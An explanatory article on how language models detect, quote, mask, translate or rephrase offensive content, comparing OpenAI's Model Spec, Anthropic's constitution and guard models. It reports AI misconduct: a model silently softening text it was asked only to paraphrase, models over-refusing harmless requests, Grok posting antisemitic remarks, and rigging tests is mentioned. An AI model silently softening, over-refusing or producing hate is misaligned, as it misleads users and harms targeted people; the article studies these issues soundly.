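# How AI systems detect offensive content and rephrase it instead of repeating it

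## The task and the choices a system faces

Offensive content is text that insults, demeans or threatens a person or group, or that uses words widely taken to do so. "You're an idiot" is a mild case. Language models, the programs behind chatbots and many translation and writing tools, process such text in users' messages, in documents they are asked to translate or summarise, and in their own drafts. A system has to recognise the offensive passage and then handle it. *DetoxLLM* (Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan, 2024) points out that a program which only detects toxic language can offer only deletion, whereas rewriting can keep whatever is useful in the message.

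### Terms

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, treat "offensive content" as an umbrella term for toxicity, hate speech and abusive language. They add that whether a text is offensive is subjective and depends on community norms, so every "offensive" label reflects somebody's judgement.

Researchers measure offensiveness as *toxicity*, usually with a score from 0 to 1 from a classifier (a program trained to sort texts into categories). "That's a stupid idea" would normally score higher than "I disagree". Many published scores come from Perspective API, a free service run by Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service also scores narrower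 attributes, such as insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. It will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, but a decade of research relies on it.

*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that Perspective's score does not correspond to how severe a comment is, how common such comments are, or how many human readers would agree about it. Perspective also scores each text without information about the sender, the target or the conversation. The definition of toxicity is itself open to dispute. The paper cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, so toxic text can hold readers as well as drive them away. Toxicity is also broader than hate speech, which targets people for protected characteristics such as religion or disability.

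A *slur* is a word whose ordinary use demeans a group of people. The usual example, in masked form, is the n-word. Gray (2024), in *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances*, separates slurs from swear words, from insults such as "jerk", and from negative factual descriptions such as "thief". Calling someone a thief can be fair if the person steals, but on this account a slur aimed at its target seems never to be fair, because it demeans people for belonging to a group, and membership is morally irrelevant. A slur can demean people even when no one who hears it takes offence, so the absence of a complaint is poor evidence that nobody was wronged. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example of a racial slur at a Ku Klux Klan rally, which demeans Black people even if none are present.

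A *third party* is any person or group that a text mentions or affects, other than the person instructing the system. If a user asks a chatbot to polish a rude review of a waiter, the waiter is the third party. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) studies language models as labellers of online comments. For one set of Reddit posts, the question given to the models covers attacks on individuals, on identity groups such as a nationality, and on affiliation groups such as a profession or a political party.

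Using a word means saying something with it, while mentioning it means quoting or discussing the word or someone's use of it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gives the example that "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has 7 letters" mentions it. People can lose their jobs when mentioning a slur is treated as using it. Gray recounts how a Wisconsin school district with a zero-tolerance policy fired a Black security guard for telling a student not to call him the n-word. Automatic systems confuse use and mention often enough that researchers test for this error separately.

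### Where a system can act

A system can first act before the model generates anything, by running a *detector* on the user's input and then blocking it or attaching a warning. A detector is any program that labels or scores text as offensive. Dinan and colleagues report that most detection for chatbots at the time relied on keywords, and that some researchers had begun training classifiers on examples that crowd workers wrote to fool them. A keyword list gives the same result whether a user pastes an insult to report it or uses it to insult someone.

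Developers can also change how a model generates text. They can remove offensive text from the training data, train the model further on a small curated set of examples, or intervene as it picks each word, making toxic continuations less likely or blocking listed phrases. Cleaning the data does not fully solve the problem. Dinan and colleagues cite work in which chatbots trained on clean data still sometimes responded to abuse with aggression.

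A detector can check a draft response before the user sees it, and the system can send a canned response instead if the detector flags the draft. The detector can be a *guard model*, a language model trained or instructed to check another model's inputs and outputs against a policy. The check has to cover the conversation as well as the draft, because "I agree with you!" is harmless on its own but not as a reply to a hateful remark. Dinan and colleagues name this failure after ELIZA, an early chatbot that turned users' own phrases into replies.

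A system can also rewrite a flagged draft, and users ask it to rewrite other people's text. Researchers use the term *text detoxification* for rewriting offensive text in neutral words while keeping its meaning.

### Five treatments of a passage

Suppose a user pastes in a message that a colleague, Martin, sent about another employee, Dana:

> Dana missed the deadline again. That lazy cow has cost us two weekends, and people like her shouldn't be let near a client.

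The table shows what a system could do with the middle of it.

| Treatment | Output |
|---|---|
| Repeat word for word | That lazy cow has cost us two weekends. |
| Quote with attribution | Martin wrote: "That lazy cow has cost us two weekends." |
| Mask the word | Martin wrote: "That lazy c-- has cost us two weekends." |
| Rephrase | Martin thinks Dana does not work hard enough and blames her for two lost weekends. |
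| Decline | A short statement that the system will not produce the passage, perhaps with an alternative |

*Slurs in quarantine* (Cepollaro, Sulpizio and colleagues, 2024) compared Italian slurs and insults stated outright with the same words in reported speech, and found that every form of reporting lowered the perceived offence but none removed it. For slurs, but not for insults, indirect speech (X said that Y is an S) offended more than direct quotation (X said: "Y is an S"). The researchers hypothesise that speakers use quotation marks to distance themselves from the slur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem in English, where an indirect report such as "Sue said that that jerk Steve is on time" tends to sound like the reporter's own view of Steve. If a system has to repeat a slur, it is better to put it in quotation marks.

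Masking an offensive word is a way to reduce the shock of seeing it. Gray distinguishes affective offence, an emotional reaction, from moral offence, and argues that any utterance of a slur, even a quotation, can cause affective offence. Journalists and academics now often replace letters with asterisks or write "the n-word". This has little downside when readers can fill in the letters. When they can't, masking may do harm, because a reader of "lazy c--" could easily guess a worse word than the one Martin wrote.

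Rephrasing can keep the rudeness or remove it. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, a model paraphrased comments under an instruction not to change how polite or rude they were. Detoxification aims to remove the rudeness. *AraDetox* (2026), a dataset of Arabic rewrites, turns "No, you are the dog, you pig" into "No, rather, you are the one behaving in an unacceptable manner", which keeps the criticism but removes much of the anger.

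*Unrequested softening* occurs when a model makes offensive text milder although the user asked only for a paraphrase, translation or summary. In *What's Taboo for You?*, Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini only to paraphrase more than 23,000 sentences containing slang, slurs and other sensitive expressions, three times each. The model refused outright in 232 of 70,041 cases, but it systematically moved derogatory and taboo sentences towards milder language. Such softening is harder to notice than a refusal, because the user receives a fluent answer and may never compare it with the original.

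### One message, five requests

Someone who asks for a summary of Martin's message mostly wants to know what he is complaining about. A rephrasing that attributes the complaints to him is enough: Martin says that Dana missed another deadline, blames her for two lost weekends, does not want her near clients, and insults her. The summary has to mention the insult but does not need to quote it. Without the mention, the user may mistake the message for an ordinary work dispute, Martin seems more civil than he was, and Dana loses a record of how he spoke about her.

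A translation has to repeat the insult in the target language at the same strength, because the user may be a manager who cannot read Martin's language and needs to judge how serious the message is. "Cow" may be a harsher insult in the target language, a milder one or no insult at all, so a good translation uses an equivalent and adds a note where none exists. This is fair to Martin, who should answer only for what he wrote. A gentler version would do little for Dana, since the user already has the original and would only misjudge it.

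The reply to Martin is sent in the user's name, so it should mention the insult only to object to it. The system can answer the point about the deadline in neutral terms and, if the user wishes, say that the remarks about Dana were out of line. A short quotation may help to show Martin which words the user means. The larger risk is expressing agreement with the insult. A friendly opening such as "I know, she's impossible" would pass a keyword filter, but the user would be joining in the attack on Dana.

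In a complaint to the personnel office, the system should quote the insult in full, with Martin's name, the date and the surrounding sentences. Gligorić and colleagues list legal disclosures and personal testimony among the settings where people have to mention harmful language in order to deal with it. If the complaint says only that "Martin made demeaning remarks", the office cannot judge how bad they were, and a masked word has the same problem unless the user attaches the original. Exact words also protect Martin, because "sexist abuse" is a more serious charge than "lazy cow", and the office can decide whether the phrase supports it. Quoting the insult puts it in a formal file that Dana may have to read, but a vague complaint would serve her worse.

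Then the user asks for something nastier to call Dana. Declining protects Dana, a real person with no say in the conversation, from new abuse written by the system. The system can instead offer a blunt account of the missed deadline, which is more useful to the user and less likely to make the user the subject of the next complaint. This also keeps Martin out of an escalation he did not write. The case for complying is that people vent, and an insult that never leaves the chat window may hurt nobody, but the system cannot predict whether it will stay there. Consent would change the matter, but Dana has not asked to be insulted. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's published rules for its models, says that a user's request to be roasted should generally outrank the default against abuse.

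Any fixed policy fails on at least one of these five requests. If the system always rephrases, the complaint loses its evidence and the translation becomes inaccurate. If it always reproduces the words, it puts abuse in its reply, and it can't handle the request for a sharper insult because that insult doesn't exist yet. If it always refuses, it turns away a user who is trying to report the insult and does nothing for Dana. The choice depends on whether the task needs the exact words and on whose statement the output will be.

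### Offensive wording and offensive claims

Removing "cow" from Martin's message would change its wording but none of its claims about Dana. "People like her shouldn't be let near a client" contains no rude word, but the claim itself is offensive, so a more polite version ("colleagues of her type may not be suited to client work") would be no better for Dana. "Lazy" is somewhere in between, because it is rude and also accuses her of not working hard.

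Khondaker and colleagues call a text *non-detoxifiable* if nobody can remove the toxicity without changing the meaning. Their system explains why the input is toxic, then generates a non-toxic version. A second model, trained to recognise paraphrases, compares the two texts, and the system warns the user if the meanings differ. For example, rewriting "people from that village are born thieves" as "people from that village have their own customs" removes the toxicity but changes the meaning, so it should trigger the warning. A summary can report the claim accurately without endorsing it, as in "the writer claims that people from that village are born thieves", but this does not help a writer who wants to post the claim in the first person.

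Much of the research on rewriting addresses only wording. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (2024) covers vulgar or profane language and excludes deep insults and hate. It lists 3,521 toxic sentences and 1,103 detoxified ones in German, and 1,380 and 1,000 in Chinese. The detoxified sets hold between 1,000 and 1,181 sentences in all five languages, so their sizes seem to reflect a target rather than how much of the text could be cleaned up. In *LLM in the Loop* (2025), GPT-4o mini did the rewriting, and the researchers dropped texts that kept triggering refusals because these might be meaningless or beyond repair. A refusal doesn't show that a text is either, since models also refuse harmless requests. The researchers had chosen GPT-4o mini because GPT-4o did this more often.

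### Measures and kinds of evidence

*Precision* is the share of flagged texts that are offensive. *Recall* is the share of offensive texts that the detector flags. A *false positive* is an inoffensive text that the detector flags. Suppose 1,000 comments include 50 offensive ones, and a detector flags 60 comments, 40 of them offensive. Its precision is 40 out of 60, or 67%, and its recall is 40 out of 50, or 80%. The other 20 flagged comments are false positives. Precision depends heavily on how rare offensive texts are. On a forum with only 5 offensive comments in 1,000, the same detector with the same error rates would flag 4 of them and about 21 inoffensive ones, and its precision would drop to 16%.

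Published rules are evidence of what a developer intends, but OpenAI says its Model Spec is not a claim that its models already follow it perfectly. Labelled tests of detectors measure agreement with whoever wrote the labels, and Hartmann and colleagues warn that such agreement does not establish that the labels capture the right thing. Studies of human judgement, such as the Italian experiment by Cepollaro and colleagues, can measure how offensive people find a phrase in a given language and form, but not whether a system should print it.

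Scored rewriting tasks allow methods to be compared, but only on the kinds of text the organisers include. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition covering 15 languages, notes that the task was limited to explicitly toxic texts with some neutral content to preserve, and excluded sarcasm and coded hate speech. Experiments on models' own output can isolate the effect of one change in training or instructions, but they often rely on a detector to score the results, and updating the detector can change the scores. Hartmann and colleagues describe a case in which researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard set of test prompts, with a later version of the Perspective detector, and the number labelled toxic fell by 49% even though the prompts were the same.

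Audits of default behaviour, like the paraphrasing test by Ferrara and colleagues, show how a model treats an insult when it has no instructions for doing so. They describe one model under one prompt, and that test used a version of GPT-4o-mini from July 2024. Records of deployed systems cover real users, but so much changes at once on a live platform that causes are hard to identify. Field trials that randomly assign users to different versions can identify a cause, but only for the platform and period they cover.

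## What developers' written rules require

OpenAI publishes its rules for its models in the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes its own in a constitution. Both documents protect people whom a text insults, but not everyone equally. Under OpenAI's rules, for example, a user can have the model insult someone's baldness but not their religion.

### How OpenAI ranks its rules

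The October 2025 Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gives each rule one of five levels of authority. No instruction can override a root rule. Only OpenAI can vary a system rule, for example for younger users. Developers, who build products on the models, can override developer-level rules. Developers and users can both override user-level rules with an explicit instruction. Context alone can override a guideline, so someone who asks for a realistic pirate does not also have to ask for swearing.

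Different kinds of offensive content fall at different levels:

| Content | Level | Can a user lift the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing | Guideline | Yes, even by implication |
| Abuse of an individual | User | Yes, by explicit instruction |
| Hateful content about a protected group | Root | No |
| Praise for violent extremism | Root | No |

OpenAI prefers the lower levels because it wants to avoid paternalism. It reserves root rules for limits it considers necessary for everyone who uses its models.

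### Hateful content and its quotation

OpenAI's root rule on hate forbids content that targets protected groups, such as those defined by race, religion, gender, sexual orientation or disability. It covers slurs, insults and any language that demeans or dehumanises. A model may still refer to hateful content or depict it objectively if the context is critical, analytical or educational and the model does not endorse the content. This is close to the distinction between use and mention, but stricter, because the mention must also have a suitable purpose.

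OpenAI illustrates its rules with sample requests, each followed by an approved reply, a rejected one or both. In one, a user has run out of ways to taunt a schoolmate for being gay and asks for more. The approved reply declines and offers to think up jokes that don't put anyone down. In another, a user asks for reasons to put Christians into camps, and the approved reply offers instead to explain how religious groups have been persecuted. OpenAI treats criticism of a practice differently. When a user asks for a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy for gay and trans people is harmful, the rejected reply is a refusal.

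The rules on extremism give the most useful example of how to handle quotation. A user asks for a piece of propaganda that calls an ethnic group parasites and for an explanation of why it is harmful. Both sample replies put the same line about Jews in quotation marks. The approved reply labels it as an excerpt from a 1930s antisemitic leaflet, reproduced for education, and explains that it dehumanises people. The rejected reply adds only that the line appears in historical materials from the 1930s and was a common slogan.

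By this standard, a source and a date are not enough to make a hateful quotation acceptable. But the rejected reply also leaves out the explanation the user asked for. If a museum curator wanted only the slogan's exact wording for a label, the example would therefore not show whether the model could give it without comment. The museum would probably count as an educational context.

Critical framing does not make new propaganda acceptable. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for a pamphlet to persuade young people to join Islamic State. The rejected reply condemns the group's brutality but still writes the pamphlet, and OpenAI comments that a disclaimer makes no difference. The pamphlet would give recruiters new material, whereas the 1930s leaflet already exists and readers can learn from it.

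### Abuse of individuals

People attacked in a text for other reasons get weaker protection. By default, OpenAI's models should avoid gratuitous abuse, harassment or negativity towards individuals. This default doesn't apply if someone explicitly asks for abuse in a context that breaks no other rule.

In one example, a user says, "I hate my coworker. He types so slow". The approved reply sympathises with the user's frustration. The rejected one mocks the coworker, calling him a genius who must find it exhausting to remember where the keys are. The user might well enjoy the joke, but didn't ask anyone to ridicule the coworker. Someone who complains about Dana, the employee in Martin's message, should likewise get help with the missed deadline and no new insults.

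In the next example, a computer science professor who describes himself as short and balding asks for a roast. The approved reply makes fun of his height and hairline, and OpenAI counts a refusal as a violation. The professor consented by asking to be roasted himself, but OpenAI's rule mentions only the explicit instruction. As worded, it would also let a user request insults about Dana, who hasn't consented, as long as they didn't target her sex or other protected characteristics. The rule would allow "lazy" but probably not "cow", which people use mainly against women.

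This is a gap in the rule. OpenAI's separate usage policies forbid customers from using its services for harassment or defamation, but they regulate what people do with the output. The Model Spec would protect Dana better if its rule depended on whether the target of an insult had consented, or at least on whether the target was a private person outside the conversation.

Two requests for a roommate advertisement show how OpenAI distinguishes its hate rule from its abuse rule. Both users want someone fun and active for a flat in Brooklyn, but one adds "No white people" and the other adds "No parents". The approved reply to the first user drops the racial exclusion and explains why. The second user gets the advertisement as requested, and OpenAI treats a refusal as the wrong response. The different treatment depends on whom the advertisement excludes. A detector that looked for offensive vocabulary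 would pass both requests, because neither contains a rude word.

Parents are an awkward choice for the permitted case because American housing law has protected families with children since 1988, although a federal appeals court held in 2012 that the law does not apply to choosing roommates. OpenAI's list of protected groups ends in "etc.", so even this root rule leaves some cases to the model's judgement.

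### Translating a hateful post

Under a root rule from OpenAI, models should translate, paraphrase, summarise, classify or correct text that a user supplies, even if the result would normally be off limits as "restricted or sensitive content". For example, a user might paste in a foreign-language post that calls an immigrant group vermin and ask for an English translation. Models may use only what the user has provided, without adding disallowed material, filling in missing parts or fetching the text from a link.

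OpenAI argues that the user already has the text, so transforming it adds little risk, and that simpler tools can do much of the same work. It also cites legitimate uses such as content moderation and annotation.

The exception applies only to limits on sensitive content, so whether the model should translate the post depends on whether hateful content counts as sensitive. OpenAI's definition of sensitive content gives erotica and gore as examples and does not mention hate. But the hate rule appears under the heading on sensitive content, between the rules on erotica and transformations, and it allows for educational contexts, as the definition does. The better reading is therefore that hate is sensitive content and the model should translate the post. OpenAI absolutely prohibits only sexual content involving minors, and that prohibition covers even transformations of the user's own text.

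On a narrower reading, the ban on hate still applies, and the translation needs a critical, analytical or educational context. A moderator who explained the job would meet that requirement, but someone who pasted in the post without explanation might not, unless the model added context itself, for instance by introducing the translation as the content of the post and noting that it dehumanises immigrants.

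Another clause, which tells the model to default to inaction when two root rules conflict, could produce a refusal. The hate rule and the transformation rule are both root rules, so a model that treated them as conflicting would not translate hateful text. An example involving hateful text could clarify whether they conflict, but OpenAI's two examples of transformations are a German translation of a question about buying cannabis and a table of phone numbers from an alumni directory.

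OpenAI's argument about risk is also weaker for hateful posts than for most text. A user who cannot read the original does not effectively have its content, and a translation can expose new readers to the abuse, including the people it attacks. But members of the immigrant group may need the translation to learn what others are writing about them or to report it, and refusing would stop few propagandists, who can use an ordinary translation program. The case for translating is stronger, especially because the rule covers only information. An automated agent could translate the post but could not justify publishing it as part of the translation.

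Under the ban on filling in missing parts, if the post contains a slur with its letters replaced by asterisks, the translation should leave the word masked. The ban on additions limits how offensive the translation can be, but the transformation rule sets no lower limit. Translating "vermin" as "unwelcome guests" would add nothing disallowed, but it would still be a bad translation.

A model can classify hateful posts that a moderator pastes in, but it should not write new ones to train a detector. OpenAI rules out generating new disallowed material even for research that seems legitimate. This is hard to reconcile with its statement that sensitive content is acceptable in educational contexts, so a researcher could reasonably expect a model either to comply or to refuse.

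### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI has revised the Model Spec several times since then. According to its *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles for teenage users in December 2025, and guidance on false premises and the limits of a model's abilities in August 2026. The largest revision came on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new edition organises the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

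Of the five core values in OpenAI's Model Spec, care is the most relevant to the treatment of third parties. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes considering the circumstances of the people affected and following relevant social and professional norms. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, also lists a principle on social norms among the additions. Such a principle could matter when a user wants to reply to a rude colleague but gives no instruction about tone.

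In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts and found the ranking of authority fundamentally unchanged. He regrets that OpenAI removed "kindness" and a section on loving humanity, a change the company described as retiring style guidance. Kindness had been in the Spec since its first edition in 2024, when OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* listed a default to "encourage fairness and kindness, and discourage hate".

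OpenAI's release notes on these revisions do not mention any change to the rules on hate, abuse or transformations. This is weak evidence that the rules stayed the same, because the notes are short. The October 2026 note, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, refers to adjusted "behavioral defaults" without naming them. These could include the rule against abuse, which is a default.

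In a new passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI notes that a user might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise this and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its guess about what the user will later want as the user's decision. So if someone asks for help with the grammar of a furious reply, the model can point out that the last line may backfire, but it should not replace that line with something friendlier without saying so.

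### Claude's constitution

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic defines a model's "principals" as the people whose instructions count and on whose behalf the model acts (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). They include operators (the businesses and developers who build on Claude) and the users of their products. The model should also weigh the interests of others, such as third parties in a conversation, but their instructions don't count in the same way.

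In the Martin example, the user is a principal, and Martin and Dana are not. If Martin's message had included "forward this to the whole team", Claude would not have to obey. OpenAI reaches the same result by giving quoted text no authority unless someone with authority grants it. Claude must still consider Martin's interests when it helps the user with a complaint about him.

Anthropic's constitution guarantees users basic dignity. An operator can narrow Claude's tasks or give it a persona, but cannot make it demean users in ways they would not want. A comedy service could still have Claude roast customers who signed up to be roasted. OpenAI's rule against abuse, by contrast, lets a developer override the default with an explicit instruction and does not mention what the user wants.

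Third parties get no matching guarantee, though Anthropic warns against discriminatory jokes and against helping people make defamatory claims about real individuals. Rephrasing cannot fix some defamatory claims. "Dana has been taking money from the petty cash" is polite, but if it is false, Dana could lose her job. The closest OpenAI's Model Spec comes to this point is listing inaccurate and damaging information about a person among the mistakes a model can make.

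| Person | Model Spec, October 2025 | Claude's constitution, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Default against abuse, which a developer or the user can lift | Basic dignity, which an operator cannot remove |
| Someone attacked for a protected characteristic | Root ban on hateful content | Interests that count, and a warning about discriminatory jokes |
| Anyone else whom a text insults | Default against abuse, which a developer or the user can lift | Interests that count, and a warning about defamatory claims |

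Anthropic also says that Claude should be open about declining any part of a task, because passing off a weaker result as its best work is a form of dishonesty. Claude need not always give its reasons for declining. Likewise, if it cannot find a proper way to make a program pass its tests, it should tell the user and not rig the code to pass. Askell and colleagues add that a user who asks for better flow in an essay probably does not want changes to its content.

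These principles rule out softening offensive text unless the user asks for it. If a model turns "lazy cow" into "unmotivated colleague" without telling the user, it presents a weaker result as a translation. If it leaves out the insult and says so, the translation is still incomplete, but the user knows to look elsewhere. OpenAI has a comparable requirement for cases where local law forces a model to leave something out. The model must tell the user what type of information it removed and why.

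### Rules from other developers and from China

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), by Glaese, McAleese and colleagues at the laboratory DeepMind, describes an early set of written rules. The researchers trained a chatbot called Sparrow to follow 23 rules, including bans on threats, insults, stereotypes and hateful remarks about identity. They asked participants to try to make the chatbot break one particular rule at a time, then used the participants' judgements in training. Sparrow still broke the rules in 8% of these conversations. Because each rule was narrow, the researchers could see which ones failed, which they could not have done with a single instruction to be harmless.

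Under Google's policy guidelines, the Gemini app should not produce malicious attacks, bullying or threats against individuals or groups. As written, this gives a private person like Dana more protection than OpenAI's default does, because the guidelines do not let users remove the limit by asking.

An internal Meta document was more permissive. Reuters reported on it in August 2025, and Meta confirmed that it was authentic. The document banned hate speech but let Meta's chatbots write statements that demean people for protected characteristics, such as a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. Such a paragraph can make a hateful claim without using slurs. Allowing it is the reverse of OpenAI's approach to the roommate advertisement, where polite wording does not make a racial exclusion acceptable.

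Instructions to imitate surrounding text can also lead a model to write offensive content. After the chatbot Grok posted antisemitic remarks on the platform X in July 2025, its developer, xAI, blamed a set of instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post being answered, which would mean replying to hateful posts in a hateful tone.

China treats insults partly as a matter of personal rights. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), the forerunner of a national standard that took effect in November 2025, lists 31 risks for providers to control. They include discrimination by ethnicity, belief, sex, age, health and occupation, and violations of a person's reputation or honour. Under the Chinese Civil Code, an insult can violate the right to reputation even if it makes no false claim, so a private person has some protection even when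 the insult doesn't concern a protected characteristic.

The Chinese document also requires a service to refuse at least 95% of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. The 5% limit matters for people who quote abuse to report it, because without it a provider could pass by refusing anything that looks offensive. But the document also requires providers to control political content that the state prohibits, so a high refusal rate can reflect censorship as well as protection from insults.

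### Fixed rules or case-by-case judgement

Askell and colleagues mostly prefer judgement to fixed rules, but they acknowledge the advantages of rules. Rules are predictable, and outsiders can see when a model breaks one. Rules also don't depend on the model's judgement, and they make it harder for a user to talk the model into bad behaviour. For example, if a model never writes new hateful content about a protected group, a user gains nothing by pretending to be a novelist or a teacher.

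OpenAI also gives a practical reason for written defaults. A model could in theory work out the right behaviour from general principles each time, but OpenAI considers this impractical, and people would find the results harder to predict. In the October 2026 edition, OpenAI also warns that a model which privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines that person's agency. When rewriting a message, for example, a model might decide that the user would be happier with a kinder one.

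The argument for judgement is that no list of rules covers every situation, as the five requests about Martin's message show. A ban on slurs could include exceptions for complaints, translations and history lessons, which would help, but those exceptions would not cover a court transcript or a song lyric. Anthropic adds that refusing is never automatically safe, because unhelpful answers have downsides too.

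Anthropic's other argument is that training a model in even a narrow behaviour can change its general character, which Askell and colleagues present as the company's current understanding. Their example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever a conversation turns emotional. A model that had to follow this rule even when it didn't help the user might learn to care more about protecting itself than about the person. By the same reasoning, a model trained to refuse every text containing a slur might become evasive with people who report abuse.

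Anthropic says rules work better when errors are severe, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would invite manipulation. Requests for new hateful content meet at least the last condition, because people who want it have a strong incentive to invent an excuse. Quoting or translating a text the user already has is less dangerous, and the right answer depends more on the purpose. It is therefore sensible to ban new hateful content firmly and use judgement about quotation and translation. OpenAI's rules come close to this by combining a root-level ban with an exception for context.

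The two companies differ less than their documents suggest. The constitution contains some absolute limits, and OpenAI's guidelines leave room for context. Mowshowitz thinks the October 2026 edition widened the contrast, because OpenAI kept principles of action and dropped language about character. Yet in its announcement, OpenAI stresses good judgement in situations that instructions do not address. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Some older examples are just as obvious, such as the one showing that a chatbot should not write a recruitment pamphlet for Islamic State, but no example covers translating a hateful post.

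### Whether models follow the rules

OpenAI says that its models do not fully follow the Model Spec, and Cornelißen notes that this caveat still applies to the October 2026 edition. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution's ideals. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) presented early results from prompts the company uses to test whether its models follow each principle. Such tests are useful, but they are not independent, because the company writes the rules, trains the model and chooses the prompts.

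*SpecEval* (2025), a paper by outside researchers, tests whether models follow their developers' published rules. A developer's document is broken into separate statements about behaviour, and a language model writes prompts to test each one. The model under test answers, and another model judges whether the answer complies with the statement. The researchers paid particular attention to cases where the judge came from the same developer as the document and the tested model. A developer can hardly blame an outsider's reading of its rules when its own model finds that another of its models breaks them.

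The researchers tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements and found systematic inconsistencies, with compliance gaps of up to 20% across providers. Those figures cover everything from safety limits to traits such as empathy, so they do not measure how often a model breaks the rule against abuse. A judge from the same developer may also share the tested model's blind spots. If both treat "unmotivated colleague" as a fair translation of "lazy cow", the test will record no violation. Because each prompt targets a single statement, the method is better suited to finding plain breaches than to cases like the hateful post, where it is hard to decide which rule applies.

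## How detectors work and how they score on labelled tests

A system has to recognise insults and hate before it can apply any rule about them. The simplest detectors look for words on a list, and the newest are language models that take a written policy as part of their input. The best detectors now make very few mistakes on short English sentences written as tests, but they make far more on real comments, veiled insults and text in many other languages.

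### Word lists and trained classifiers

A word-list filter converts a message to lower case, splits it into words and flags it if any word is on the list. This is fast, uses little computing power and lets a moderator see exactly which word caused the flag. But a list that contained "cow" would flag many harmless messages on a farming forum as well as Martin's insult to Dana. It would miss "people like her shouldn't be let near a client", because no word in it is rude. Writers can also evade the filter by replacing a letter with a digit or putting spaces between letters.

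A trained classifier learns from a large number of comments that people have rated. A training program adjusts the classifier until its scores come close to those ratings. The classifier can then score comments that nobody has rated. Perspective API is the best-known example. Hartmann and colleagues report that it covers 18 languages and was trained on 38 million records.

A classifier's scores depend on the question its raters answered. Perspective's published definition requires a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to make people leave a discussion, but the instructions for raters required only one of the two. A rude remark that would drive nobody away could therefore count as toxic in training. Hartmann and colleagues also note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from its documentation, so an insult later in the text had no effect on the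 score.

Many newer classifiers are fine-tuned transformers, neural networks that represent each word in light of the words around it. Developers start with a model such as Google's BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from a huge amount of text. They add a small output layer for the labels they need, such as "hateful" and "not hateful", and train the model further on labelled comments. Tens of thousands of comments can be enough, because the model doesn't have to learn the language from scratch.

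A trained detector may work well only on comments like those it was trained on. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026), in *To Jev or Not*, trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one collection of texts at a time and tested it on others. They measured performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if precision and recall are both high, averaged over hateful and non-hateful texts (macro-F1). DistilBERT scored 0.80 to 0.82 on the collection it had been trained on, but a version trained on comments from YouTube, Reddit and Twitter scored only 0.27 on sentences that other researchers had written to test detectors.

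### Guard models and written policies

A guard model outputs its classification as text. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built one from a small Llama 2 model and about 14,000 labelled messages and replies, keeping a quarter of them for testing. Each request to Llama Guard has four parts: numbered categories of forbidden content with descriptions, an instruction to judge either the user or the chatbot, the conversation, and the required answer format. The model generates "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists the violated categories. Developers can use the probability of that first word as a score.

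Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) introduced a similar family of models for detecting harassment, hate speech and other harms. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) explains that ShieldGemma receives a text and a policy, and that the score for whether the text breaks the policy is calculated from the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the model's next word. A score above 0.5 counts as a violation.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models, describes a detector that labels text as safe, unsafe or "controversial". The third label is for content whose harm depends on context or on the policy. To find such content, the team split its training data in two. It trained a strict model and a lenient one on one half by changing the mix of safe and unsafe examples, then ran both on the other half. It labelled a text "controversial" if the two models disagreed.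 Developers can choose to treat these texts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode).

What a guard model flags depends first on its categories. Llama Guard's original list covers slurs and hate against people with protected characteristics but not ordinary insults, so it would not flag "lazy", and "cow" would be borderline. Qwen3Guard's list explicitly includes insults and offensive language, so a developer who wants to protect someone like Dana would have less to change.

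In principle, a developer can change the rules just by editing the text of the policy. Some models, such as CoPE, were built to apply whatever policy the developer supplies. Paschalides and colleagues tested CoPE and six other model configurations on four test sets, with and without the definition of hate speech used for each set. Adding the definition significantly improved results in 8 of the 28 comparisons and significantly worsened them in another 8. CoPE did worse with the definition on three of the four sets.

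The models may have applied the definitions faithfully and still lost points, because the people who labelled the test sets may not have followed them. Paschalides and colleagues also had to borrow a definition for one set. But the definitions changed up to 28% of a model's verdicts, so a developer who rewrites a policy should have people label a sample under the new version and check the detector against those labels.

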